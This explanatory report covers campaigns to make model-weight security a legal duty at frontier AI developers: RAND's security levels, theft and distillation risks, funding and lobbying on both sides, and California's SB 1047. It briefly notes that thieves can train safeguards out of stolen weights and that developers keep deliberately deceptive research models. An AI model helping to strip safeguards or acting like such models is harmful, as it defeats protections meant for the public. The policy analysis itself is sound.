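# Campaigns to Make Security a Legal Duty at Frontier AI Developers

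## Why frontier AI security became a matter for law

Frontier AI security is the protection of the most capable AI models, and of the code, computers and people around them, against thieves, disloyal insiders and foreign intelligence services. For most of the industry's history, each developer decided for itself how much security to have. Since 2024, advocacy groups funded largely by philanthropy have campaigned to make it a legal duty. California's governor vetoed the first such bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed a much lighter one, SB 53, a year later. New York and Illinois then passed similar laws, the European Union adopted a code of practice with a chapter on safety and security, and politicians in Washington are still arguing over a federal law that might override, or preempt, the state laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of nine bills, codes and voluntary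 schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, found security measures in all of them except a proposal from the AI company Anthropic.

The American laws apply to "frontier developers", companies that train models using more computing power than a threshold set in the statute. A "large" frontier developer also has revenue above a set threshold. Funders of a campaign to make security a legal duty need to estimate how much it would lead these companies to spend on locks, guards and engineers beyond what they would have spent anyway.

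### What a thief gets

A modern AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Developers train the model by adjusting these numbers over months, on thousands of specialised chips, until it does its job well. Anyone who copies the finished weights has the model.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the result of expensive training and can run the model for little money. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since overtaken. Running a model of that generation cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Besides the weights, the thief needs only chips and the model's architecture, the layout into which the weights fit, and it may be possible to work out the architecture from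 the weights themselves.

A copy also comes without most of the safeguards. Filters on what users ask, staff who watch for misuse and the power to close an account all stay with the developer. Other safeguards are trained into the weights, such as refusing to help with a biological weapon, but someone who holds the weights can train them away. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, have the same weakness, which CBS News described in the headline *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026). The developer cannot recall a copy either. RAND counted one irreversible leak of a leading model by 2024, "arguably two", citing models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

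Besides model weights, a rival could benefit from stealing training data, source code and the algorithmic methods that make training cheaper. RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to defend than the rest. A file of several terabytes is hard to smuggle out unnoticed, whereas an engineer can remember an architecture. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* adds unreleased models to the list of targets. Developers keep versions without safeguards for testing, and researchers deliberately train others to deceive or misbehave so that they can study the result. A thief who took one of these models would have no safeguards to remove.

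The same essay lists some recent lapses. In April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day of its restricted release. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. Neither lapse was a theft of weights, but both are evidence of ordinary carelessness around the weights, and many thefts would begin with such carelessness.

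A copier can also take much of a model's ability without access to its weights, by putting huge numbers of questions to the model and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three US security agencies said in September that six Chinese companies had done this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. A law that obliged developers to guard the weights perfectly would not stop distillation, which calls for different measures, such as limits on how many queries one account can make.

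### RAND's five security levels

Almost everyone in this debate measures security on a scale from RAND's 2024 report. RAND's team interviewed about thirty experts, about half of them current or former staff of frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways of stealing model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery to an armed break-in. With the experts' help, the team scored how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. A security level (SL) is the protection a system needs to stop one of those classes, and each level includes all the controls of the levels below it.

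| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login; a log of who accesses sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; outside security reviews; guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that hinders copying; an insider-threat programme; constant penetration testing |
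| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware that caps how fast data can leave; vetting of investors; four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; protection equal to that for top-secret material; eight independent layers |

Up to SL3, the list is mostly good practice applied thoroughly. At SL4, engineers can no longer trust general-purpose hardware or software-based assurances at critical points, and RAND expected the changes to reduce productivity and convenience far more than the earlier levels do. In 2024, RAND judged that achieving SL5 "is currently not possible". Some of the necessary devices did not exist, some of the work might take years, and developers would probably need help from the national security community. *AI companies are not on track to secure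 model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the work would take perhaps five years of research and a massive investment, which is an informed guess but gives the order of magnitude.

Two features of RAND's scale matter to anyone who wants to write it into a statute. First, RAND did not present its lists of controls as a complete standard or a compliance regime, and it took no position on which level a given model needs. Second, the experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. The EU's code of practice does not set a RAND level but asks each developer to state which kinds of attacker its security is meant to stop.

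On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3 (Mehta, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). That is a fair complaint about the precise score, but there is little dispute that the companies are vulnerable to the most capable state attackers. In its own risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that its current safeguards do not cover state attackers who use novel chains of software flaws, and that no frontier developer meets that standard.

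### The argument over compulsion

Why not leave the matter to the companies? The best-known answer is about competition. Security at the higher levels means isolating systems and letting fewer people near the models, and that slows research. A company that accepts the delay alone may lose ground to rivals that don't. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a later RAND study whose main subject is how other industries enforce security rules, point out that a developer may actually have a reason to hold back if it believes that its peers are not investing. (The philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy helped pay for that study. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings.)

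The first company to strengthen its security also benefits less from doing so, because thieves can steal from another developer instead. Google DeepMind (2025) made this argument, calling security "a collective-action problem" in which one developer's measures lose much of their social value unless the rest of the field adopts them. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework* of April 2026 describes the safety and security of frontier models as a "global public good". These statements carry more weight than they would from a campaigner, because Google DeepMind would have to obey any new rule. But the company proposed common industry standards and did not ask for a statute.

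A separate argument is that much of the harm from a stolen model could fall on people other than its developer. If a criminal group used the model to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients would bear most of the loss, while the developer would lose some of its lead and reputation. A company that weighs only its own losses will buy less protection than the public would want, and economists have a standard model of this problem.

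Opponents of regulation reply that model weights are the most valuable thing these companies own, so the companies already have reason to protect them without a law. There is good evidence for this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted eleven companies whose published safety policies cover the security of weights. According to another Financial Times investigation, summarised in Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026), OpenAI has hired from the CIA, put an FBI veteran in charge of corporate security and walled off parts of its offices. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence services to watch for insider risk, and at Meta even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter the building of its Superintelligence Lab. No statute required any of these measures. Opponents also argue that strict rules would burden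 small companies most, and would slow American developers while Chinese developers carried on without them.

Both sides are right, but about different attackers. A developer has a strong reason to stop competitors and extortionists, who would cost it money directly. A foreign intelligence service that secretly copies a model for its own operations may cost the developer hardly any sales. Companies left to themselves would therefore probably defend well against criminals and poorly against states, which roughly describes security at SL3 or a little below. According to Mehta, Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, reached the same conclusion as the campaigners, telling the Financial Times that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

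The campaigners' case for compulsion is strongest at SL4 and above, but that is also where the controls are most expensive, experts disagree most and some of the technology may not be ready. A law that required only the protection a prudent company already has would be far easier to pass but would change much less.

### Three kinds of security rule

"Security mandate" is a loose term for any legal rule that requires a developer to protect its models and systems, or to say how it does so. In practice, these rules come in three kinds. The sample clauses here are invented to show each kind in its simplest form.

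A disclosure duty requires a developer to describe its security practices: "A large frontier developer shall publish a description of how it protects its model weights." A company with weak security can comply by describing it honestly. Any pressure to improve comes from readers, such as customers, investors and journalists.

A duty to follow one's own plan makes the published description binding: "A large frontier developer shall comply with the security plan that it has published." A developer that departs from its plan then breaks the law, and a regulator can check its conduct against the plan. But the developer still writes the plan, and its lawyers have a motive to keep it modest and vague.

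A minimum standard, such as "A developer shall protect its model weights against theft by organised criminal groups", takes that choice away. The standard may be a list of controls, a class of attacker as in this example, or just the word "reasonable", which leaves a court or regulator to decide afterwards what the developer should have done. Only a minimum standard can make a developer aim higher than it wishes to, and only if the standard is above what the developer was already doing.

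One statute can combine different regulatory approaches. CSIS observes that the most burdensome US state bills have failed, while those closer to existing industry practice have become law.

### From a donation to a lock on the door

For a grant to an advocacy group to end as security spending that the law enforces, five things have to happen in turn.

1. Money pays for a campaign: staff, lobbyists, research, advertising.
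2. The campaign changes a bill, so that its security clause is stronger than it would have been, or exists at all.
3. The bill becomes law with that clause still in it and still binding.
4. Someone verifies what the developer does, through an audit, an inspection or a test break-in, and penalises a breach.
5. The developer spends more on security than it would have done without the law.

A campaign becomes less likely to succeed with each step in such a chain. If each step had an 80% chance of following from the one before, only about a third of campaigns would reach the end, and 80% is generous for a contested bill. The outcome also depends on the kind of rule. Under a disclosure duty, step 4 can succeed completely, with a regulator checking that every document is in place, while step 5 produces nothing except the expense of writing the documents.

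Money can also improve security outside this chain. Donations funded RAND's scale, and a developer may adopt it because a customer or its own staff insist. Companies may also tighten security while a bill is pending, hoping to make it unnecessary. A donor who cares only about preventing model theft should count these gains, but they are not enforced, and a company under pressure can reverse them.

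Step 5 is the hardest to observe because it compares what a developer spent on security with what it would have spent without the law. OpenAI has spent money on turnstiles, and Anthropic on former intelligence officers. If the companies would have paid for these anyway, the campaign can't be credited with any of that spending, even if a statute now requires it.

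## Who funds the campaigns for and against these laws

Much of the early money behind frontier AI laws came from the fortunes of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and of Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic overtook them. Its two gifts to a single pro-regulation group, Public First Action, total $40 million, roughly double the philanthropic grants in the table below. On the other side, OpenAI's president and two venture capitalists are among the largest donors to Leading the Future, a campaign network that wants light regulation and started with about $100 million.

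Very little of this money was given specifically to support or oppose model security requirements. Donors mostly gave it to organisations that work on AI policy in general, which can spend it on security provisions, whistleblower provisions or overheads. Any figure for "security advocacy" is therefore a guess at how much of this general funding went to security.

### What a gift may buy

US law limits what an organisation can do with donations according to its legal form. Donations to a charity, or 501(c)(3) after its section of the tax code, are tax-deductible. In return, the charity may not support or oppose candidates, and it may spend only a small part of its budget on lobbying. Charities can choose to have this limit set by a formula, which allows 20% of the first $500,000 of spending, falls in steps to 5%, and caps the total at $1 million a year. Under this formula, a charity that spends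 $5 million a year can spend at most $400,000 of it on lobbying. Research that presents a subject fully and fairly doesn't count as lobbying, even if it reaches a conclusion about a bill, so a think tank can do a great deal of work that the limit doesn't cover.

Private foundations face a stricter rule. A foundation pays a penalty tax if it earmarks a grant for lobbying, but it may give a charity "general support" and let the charity decide how to spend the money. That is one reason so many grants in this field are labeled "general support".

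An advocacy nonprofit, or 501(c)(4), can lobby without limit and do some election work. Its donors get no tax deduction, but it doesn't have to publish their names. Some groups have both a charity and an advocacy nonprofit. The Center for AI Safety, for example, is a charity, and its Action Fund lobbies. The Secure AI Project, a sponsor of California's SB 53, endorsed Tom Steyer for governor, which a charity could not lawfully have done. Steyer's campaign announced the endorsement in *Secure AI Project Endorses Tom Steyer for Governor*.

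A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on advertising for or against candidates if it doesn't coordinate with them. It must name its donors, but when a donor is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, the public sees the nonprofit's name, not its donors' names. The news site Transformer, in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, calculated that undisclosed donors had given at least $5.5 million through Public First Action, one such nonprofit, to super PACs that support AI safeguards. Transformer found this ironic because transparency is the nonprofit's top policy issue.

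### The philanthropic grants

Moskovitz and Tuna gave mainly through Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Nearly all its money came from the couple, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that profiles donors. Their foundation, Good Ventures, paid for many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommended. Grant notices such as Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* (2023) and Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* give an amount and a sentence or two about the recipient.

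Tallinn gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where a panel of evaluators scores applicants and Tallinn makes the final adjustments. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* gives a total of $34.33 million for the 2025 round, which covered work ranging from mathematics to pandemic prevention. The table shows the grants from both fortunes to groups that campaign on AI law, or to their charitable sister organisations.

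| Recipient | Source of the grant | When | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Open Philanthropy | November 2022 | $5,160,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | Good Ventures | April 2023 | $4,025,729 |
| Center for AI Safety | Good Ventures | October 2023 | $1,866,559 |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Open Philanthropy | Over two years | $3,000,000 |
| Center for Responsible Innovation | Open Philanthropy | Over two years | $3,000,000 |
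| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $772,000 |
| Encode | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $516,000 |
| Secure AI Project | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $383,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $289,000 |

These grants total about $19 million, all for general support. Two of the 2025 figures are a little low because the fund had already paid larger advances of $520,000 to the Secure AI Project and about $434,000 to the Center for AI Safety. The recipients also have other donors. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a page compiled from tax filings, lists $13.0 million in grants to the Center for 2023 and 2024, including $9.2 million from Good Ventures and $2.5 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

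The October 2023 grant shows how hard it is to link a donation to a bill. Good Ventures called it an "exit grant" meant to cover about a year of operations. That year covered almost the whole fight over SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, which the Center's side co-sponsored, so Moskovitz and Tuna's money was probably helping to pay the operating costs of one of the bill's sponsors. But Open Philanthropy had decided to stop funding the Center before the bill existed, most of the Center's work was research and training, and the lobbying limit would have allowed a charity of that size to spend at most a few hundred thousand dollars on the bill.

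The other two sponsors of SB 1047 were Encode and Economic Security California Action. Encode, then called Encode Justice, began as a group of teenagers who wanted young people to have a say about AI. Economic Security California Action is a mainstream progressive group. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, it contributed the idea of a public computing cluster for academics, which was then negotiated into the bill. If that is right, some of the bill's backing was unrelated to security or catastrophe.

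Moskovitz and Tuna can also pay for lobbying directly, through the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. According to Legis1, which tracks lobbying filings, the fund filed two reports of $110,000 each in the second quarter of 2026 for work with Kyle House Group, a Washington firm, and neither listed a subject. The lobbying may not have been about AI, since the fund also supports other causes. Kindora's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, a donor profile, lists support for Americans for Responsible Innovation and nearly $3 million for California YIMBY, which campaigns for more housing.

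### Research and staff

A donor can also affect a law by funding the ideas in it and the people who draft it. This takes longer than lobbying, but it avoids most of the legal limits and may matter more for a subject as technical as model security.

Open Philanthropy is a known donor to RAND's 2025 study, but its connection with the 2024 report that set out RAND's five security levels is less certain. Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on "potential risks from advanced AI", and $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both sums at his discretion. The first grant fits the 2024 report in subject and timing, so it may well have helped fund it, but the grant alone can't establish that because the money was so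 flexible. Tallinn's 2025 round added $1,022,000 for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, again as general support.

Donors can affect what RAND studies even if, as RAND maintains, they have no influence over its findings. If nobody had paid for a scale ranking attackers and security controls, legislators who wanted a minimum standard would have had little to cite except a requirement that security be "reasonable".

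Research can also quickly become a legislative proposal. In the same month as the $5.5 million grant, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott emailed contacts a plan for the government to license advanced AI, and claimed to have shared it with about forty congressional staff from both parties. Alstott asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet and stressed it was "not a RAND report". RAND said the only reason for the secrecy was that the document was unfinished. Congress did not adopt licensing, so the episode is stronger evidence of access to Congress than of influence over it.

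The Horizon Institute for Public Service places technology specialists in government and think tanks and pays their salaries, as a 1970 law permits. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows in 2022. Politico found that by 2023, Horizon fellows were working on AI or biosecurity for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading work on AI legislation with the Senate majority leader. Another fellow had joined Senator Richard Blumenthal's office directly from OpenAI while Blumenthal was proposing a licensing regime.

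Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and argued that fellows should not work on subjects where their funder has a policy position. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme doesn't pursue particular policies, screen for beliefs about AI risk or steer fellows to particular offices. That answer is slightly at odds with a 2022 planning document in which Open Philanthropy sought candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also valued ideological diversity. Congress has too few technical staff of its own, as both Zwetsloot and the critics agreed, so its offices will accept free expert help from whoever offers it.

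By 2026 people were moving between funders, developers and regulators too. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, advised California on how to carry out SB 53. Stephen Clare and Alasdair Phillips-Robins, who co-wrote it, have since gone to Coefficient Giving. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, is now at Anthropic, and Michael Chen is at the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the law. Dean Ball, who advised on the report, went to OpenAI.

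The report's notes disclose all these moves, and people with rare expertise tend to change jobs. They also went to different organizations, including a company whose president funds the other side. Still, a future dispute over whether a developer has followed its security plan may involve a regulator, a company employee and an outside critic who all worked on the same document.

### What the companies spend on lobbying

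The developers can easily outspend the philanthropists on lobbying in Washington. In the first half of 2026, Google spent about $6.5 million on federal lobbying, Microsoft about $5 million, Anthropic $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting. Anthropic's spending had nearly tripled and OpenAI's had nearly doubled. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, the most of any large technology company. That is about 27 times what the Open Philanthropy Action Fund reported for the second quarter.

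Lobbying spending has grown quickly. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) put combined third-quarter spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. The three had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026), by the reform group Issue One, counted more broadly, covering eleven technology companies and their trade associations, which together spent $20 million in the first three months of the year.

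The companies also lobby about data centres, chips and government contracts, and they disagree about regulation, so not all of this money should be counted as opposing security mandates. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the pro-regulation Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated in October 2026 when telling POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". By then, Anthropic had spent more on federal lobbying than OpenAI in the first half of the year and had promised $40 million to a group that wants more regulation.

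Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and announced another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group that supports* (2026). Two former members of Congress founded the group in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future. As a condition of the donations, the group can't use Anthropic's money to influence the election of any candidate, but it can spend it on lobbying and issue advertisements. This condition is weaker than it looks, because if Anthropic pays for the staff and the issue campaigns, the group can send more of its other donors' money to its super PACs.

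Anthropic's employees face no such condition. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, according to Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026). He and five other employees together gave more than $2.2 million, according to InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg story.

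Less of this funding supports a security mandate than the label "pro-regulation" suggests. CSIS found that Anthropic's own proposal contains no security measures. A donor who wants developers to protect their weights better therefore cannot assume that the largest contributor on the pro-regulation side is paying for that.

### The 2026 elections

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with a plan borrowed from the cryptocurrency industry, which was to raise a very large fund, punish a few candidates who favour regulation and reward friendly ones in both parties. It wants one national set of AI rules that would override state laws, presumably including their security clauses. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's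 president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among the biggest donors. They give in a personal capacity, and OpenAI says it is staying out.

Ron Conway, an investor who gave to the network's affiliates, has been involved in this fight from the start. Astral Codex Ten names him among the allies and donors of Governor Gavin Newsom who lobbied against SB 1047. In 2021 Conway had given $200,000 to the campaign to keep Newsom in office and had helped to organise technology companies behind it. Astral Codex Ten attributed the bill's defeat to decades of such favours, which the new safety movement could not match. The blog supported the bill and relied on anonymous sources, and nobody has shown that Conway changed Newsom's mind. Still, influence over a governor may never appear in totals of lobbying or campaign spending.

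Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law. In the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him, by Stan's count. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) uses federal records to put the two networks' spending on Bores at $21.3 million, out of $50.7 million for all their primaries. InternetUA, following Bloomberg, gives more than $29 million for both sides. That figure may include separate committees, such as a New York super PAC with close ties to the Bores campaign.

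By the first of these counts, Bores had the larger sum behind him, but he finished second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future had defeated its main target. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, however, so the district did not reject the policy. Bores said afterwards that the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI". For other state legislators, writing a frontier AI law can bring millions of dollars of hostile advertising, but also millions in support.

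After New York, both networks became more careful. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes the same analysis. By the end of the campaign it had spent about $10 million, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to Annie Andrews.

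AI super PACs from both camps spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Most of the Republicans either camp backed in the closest races lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) counted about $250 million in combined AI and cryptocurrency money and found that most of what was spent in races where it could affect the outcome supported losing candidates. White also explained that super PACs can still advertise very high win rates because they spread small amounts across candidates who are certain to win.

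In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank, more than the total of the grants in the table above. Legislators may now be less frightened by its threat to spend. But security hardly explains the result, because 2026 was a bad year for Republicans and for anyone voters connected with data centres.

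Neither Leading the Future nor Public First Action has been very open about its money. Transformer had reported that Leading the Future named all its donors, while Public First Action did not. But Bot Mutiny reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

### Whether a few donors are buying the rules

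The oldest of several accusations about this funding is that Moskovitz and Tuna have used their money to set priorities. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote a White House statement of AI rights, told Politico in 2023 that a network of paid experts was steering Congress towards speculative catastrophes and away from bias, misinformation and privacy. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, answered that the organisation also funds people who don't share its concerns about catastrophe.

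The criticism is weaker against security rules than against most of what the network supports, because thieves, spies and careless contractors are real threats. A legislator can think that talk of human extinction is nonsense and still want to stop a foreign intelligence service from getting model weights.

A more serious accusation is that the rules the donors support suit companies in which they have an interest. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment round in Anthropic in 2021. In 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president. Moskovitz has promised to put any return on the Anthropic investment back into philanthropy, so he would not profit personally, but the philanthropy would still have more to spend if Anthropic prospered.

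Levine and Venkatasubramanian disagreed about whether the rules would favour Anthropic and its largest rivals. Levine argued that the rules put them at a disadvantage, since they impose costs on companies with vast resources and leave start-ups alone. Venkatasubramanian replied that limits on who may build risky systems would put today's leaders in "pole position". They were arguing about licensing, where a government decides who may build at all. The state laws that have passed require no licence and spare smaller companies, so Levine's argument fits them better for now. That could change with a strict minimum standard. If protection at RAND's fourth or fifth security level costs a fortune whatever a company's size, it will strain a firm just crossing the threshold far more than OpenAI or Google.

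Another reply, from Astral Codex Ten, is that OpenAI, Meta and Google all opposed SB 1047, which would be strange if the big developers had arranged the bill for their own benefit. Their opposition rules out the theory that the industry as a whole was behind the bill, but not the suspicion about Anthropic, which came to support it after the sponsors had taken account of its comments.

That suspicion grew with Anthropic's donations. Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, reported that some lawmakers see the company's safety campaign as a way to freeze out competitors. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat who has negotiated cybersecurity agreements, explained the motive: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." The theory is plausible, since a law that requires what Anthropic already does would cost it very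 little, while a less careful rival would have to spend money to catch up. But it fits security rules less well, because Anthropic left them out of its own federal proposal.

The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) criticises both camps more broadly. It counts more than $180 million, including Anthropic's money, that AI developers, executives and investors gave to super PACs and nonprofits before the 2026 elections, and argues that so few donors giving so much drown out everyone else. Supporters of regulation can fairly answer that most people agree with them. When the two sides of the SB 1047 debate jointly wrote a neutral poll question, Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%. But a poll about a whole bill doesn't show how much security people want or what they would give up for it.

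The complaint about concentration also applies to philanthropy, even if every donor's motives are good. The pool of donors is small enough that the same few names keep appearing. Transformer, the site that criticised Public First Action for hiding its donors, belongs to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which received $783,000 in Tallinn's 2025 round. That funding evidently didn't stop the site from criticising its own side.

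A small group of donors can decide which campaigns exist. The Center for AI Policy aimed to persuade Congress to pass strong AI safety legislation. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote in a public appeal that the usual donors had declined to fund it and that it would close within thirty days without new money. The donors may have thought its work was poor, and an appeal for funds is not an impartial source. But such a group has few other potential funders. If the main funders prefer modest bills that can pass, legislators will hear much less from people who want a strict minimum standard for security, whatever its merits.

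## California's SB 1047: a security duty that was vetoed

SB 1047 would have set a minimum security standard for the largest AI developers, backed by yearly outside audits, fines and court orders. It would have covered any such company that offered services in California, wherever its headquarters were, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explained in *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024).

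Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. According to a New York Times account quoted in Astral Codex Ten, he got the idea at "A.I. salons" in the city, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology's future. Three outside groups sponsored the bill, which meant helping to write it and arguing for it: the Center for AI Safety (through its Action Fund), Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The Center probably supplied most of the technical knowledge.

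The state Senate passed an early version in May 2024 by 32 votes to 1. After a summer of lobbying and amendments, it passed the final text by 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later.

### What the final text required

The duties applied to a "covered model", meaning one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, or a large enough modification of such a model. When legislators debated the bill in June, the most advanced models had used about a tenth of that computing power, so no existing model met the definition.

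The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version sent to the governor, would have required the developer, before training began, to put in place "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification. A duty that began at release would have come too late to cover training, when weights can already be stolen, often months before the public sees a model.

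The protections also had to be "appropriate in light of the risks associated with the covered model". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would therefore need better protection than one that could not. But the word "reasonable" limited the duty to what a sensible developer would do, so a break-in would not by itself prove a violation.

The bill did not define either word, but it gave courts four things to consider when judging whether a developer had taken "reasonable care":

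- the quality of the developer's safety and security plan
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- how it compared with the plans of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks

Although the list was about reasonable "care" and the security clause required reasonable "protections", a court would very likely have applied the list to the security clause. The comparison with other developers could have kept the standard low. If every leading company were at RAND's SL3, a company at SL3 would look reasonable.

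The Attorney General would have had a good reply, because the clause named "advanced persistent threats" among the risks. The bill defined these as skilled, well-resourced adversaries who combine hacking, physical entry and deception, which fairly describes the state attackers at SL4 and SL5. A developer with no serious defence against them would have had to explain why it was reasonable to ignore a danger written into the statute. Nobody can know which argument would have won, and the first developer to be sued would have borne the legal expense of settling the question.

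Beyond this minimum standard, the bill required developers to write a safety and security protocol precise enough for an outsider to check, publish it with sensitive parts removed, and follow it. From 2026, an independent auditor would have examined compliance every year, including compliance with the security clause. The Attorney General could have demanded the full versions of the protocol and the audit report. Developers would have had 72 hours to report to the Attorney General any theft of weights that demonstrably increased the risk of catastrophe.

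The bill would also have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", stopping the training and operation of a covered model and of any copies they controlled. This would have helped against a malfunctioning model or an intruder using the developer's own servers. It would not have helped against a thief who already had a copy, because the developer would not have controlled that copy.

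### How the amendments changed it

Wiener amended the bill repeatedly. The table compares the final text with the 16 April version in the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) and the June version in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

| | April | June | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security duty | "Appropriate" protections, expressly covering theft and escape of weights | "Appropriate" protections; theft and escape no longer named | "Reasonable" and "appropriate" protections |
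| Official guidance | Developer must implement it | Developer must consider it | Developer must consider it |
| Outside audit | Where appropriate | Certificate from an accredited auditor, from 2028 | Every year from 2026 |
| Fines | No harm needed | No harm needed | Only for harm, theft or an imminent threat to public safety |
| Court orders | Only for harm or imminent risk | Only for harm or imminent risk | No such condition in the bill |
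| Oversight | New Frontier Model Division | The Division, under a new board | The board and an existing state agency |

Removing the words about theft probably changed little, since theft requires unauthorised access. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) shows that the word "reasonable" had been added to the clause by 22 August. This gave developers' lawyers somewhat more room to argue about what the duty required.

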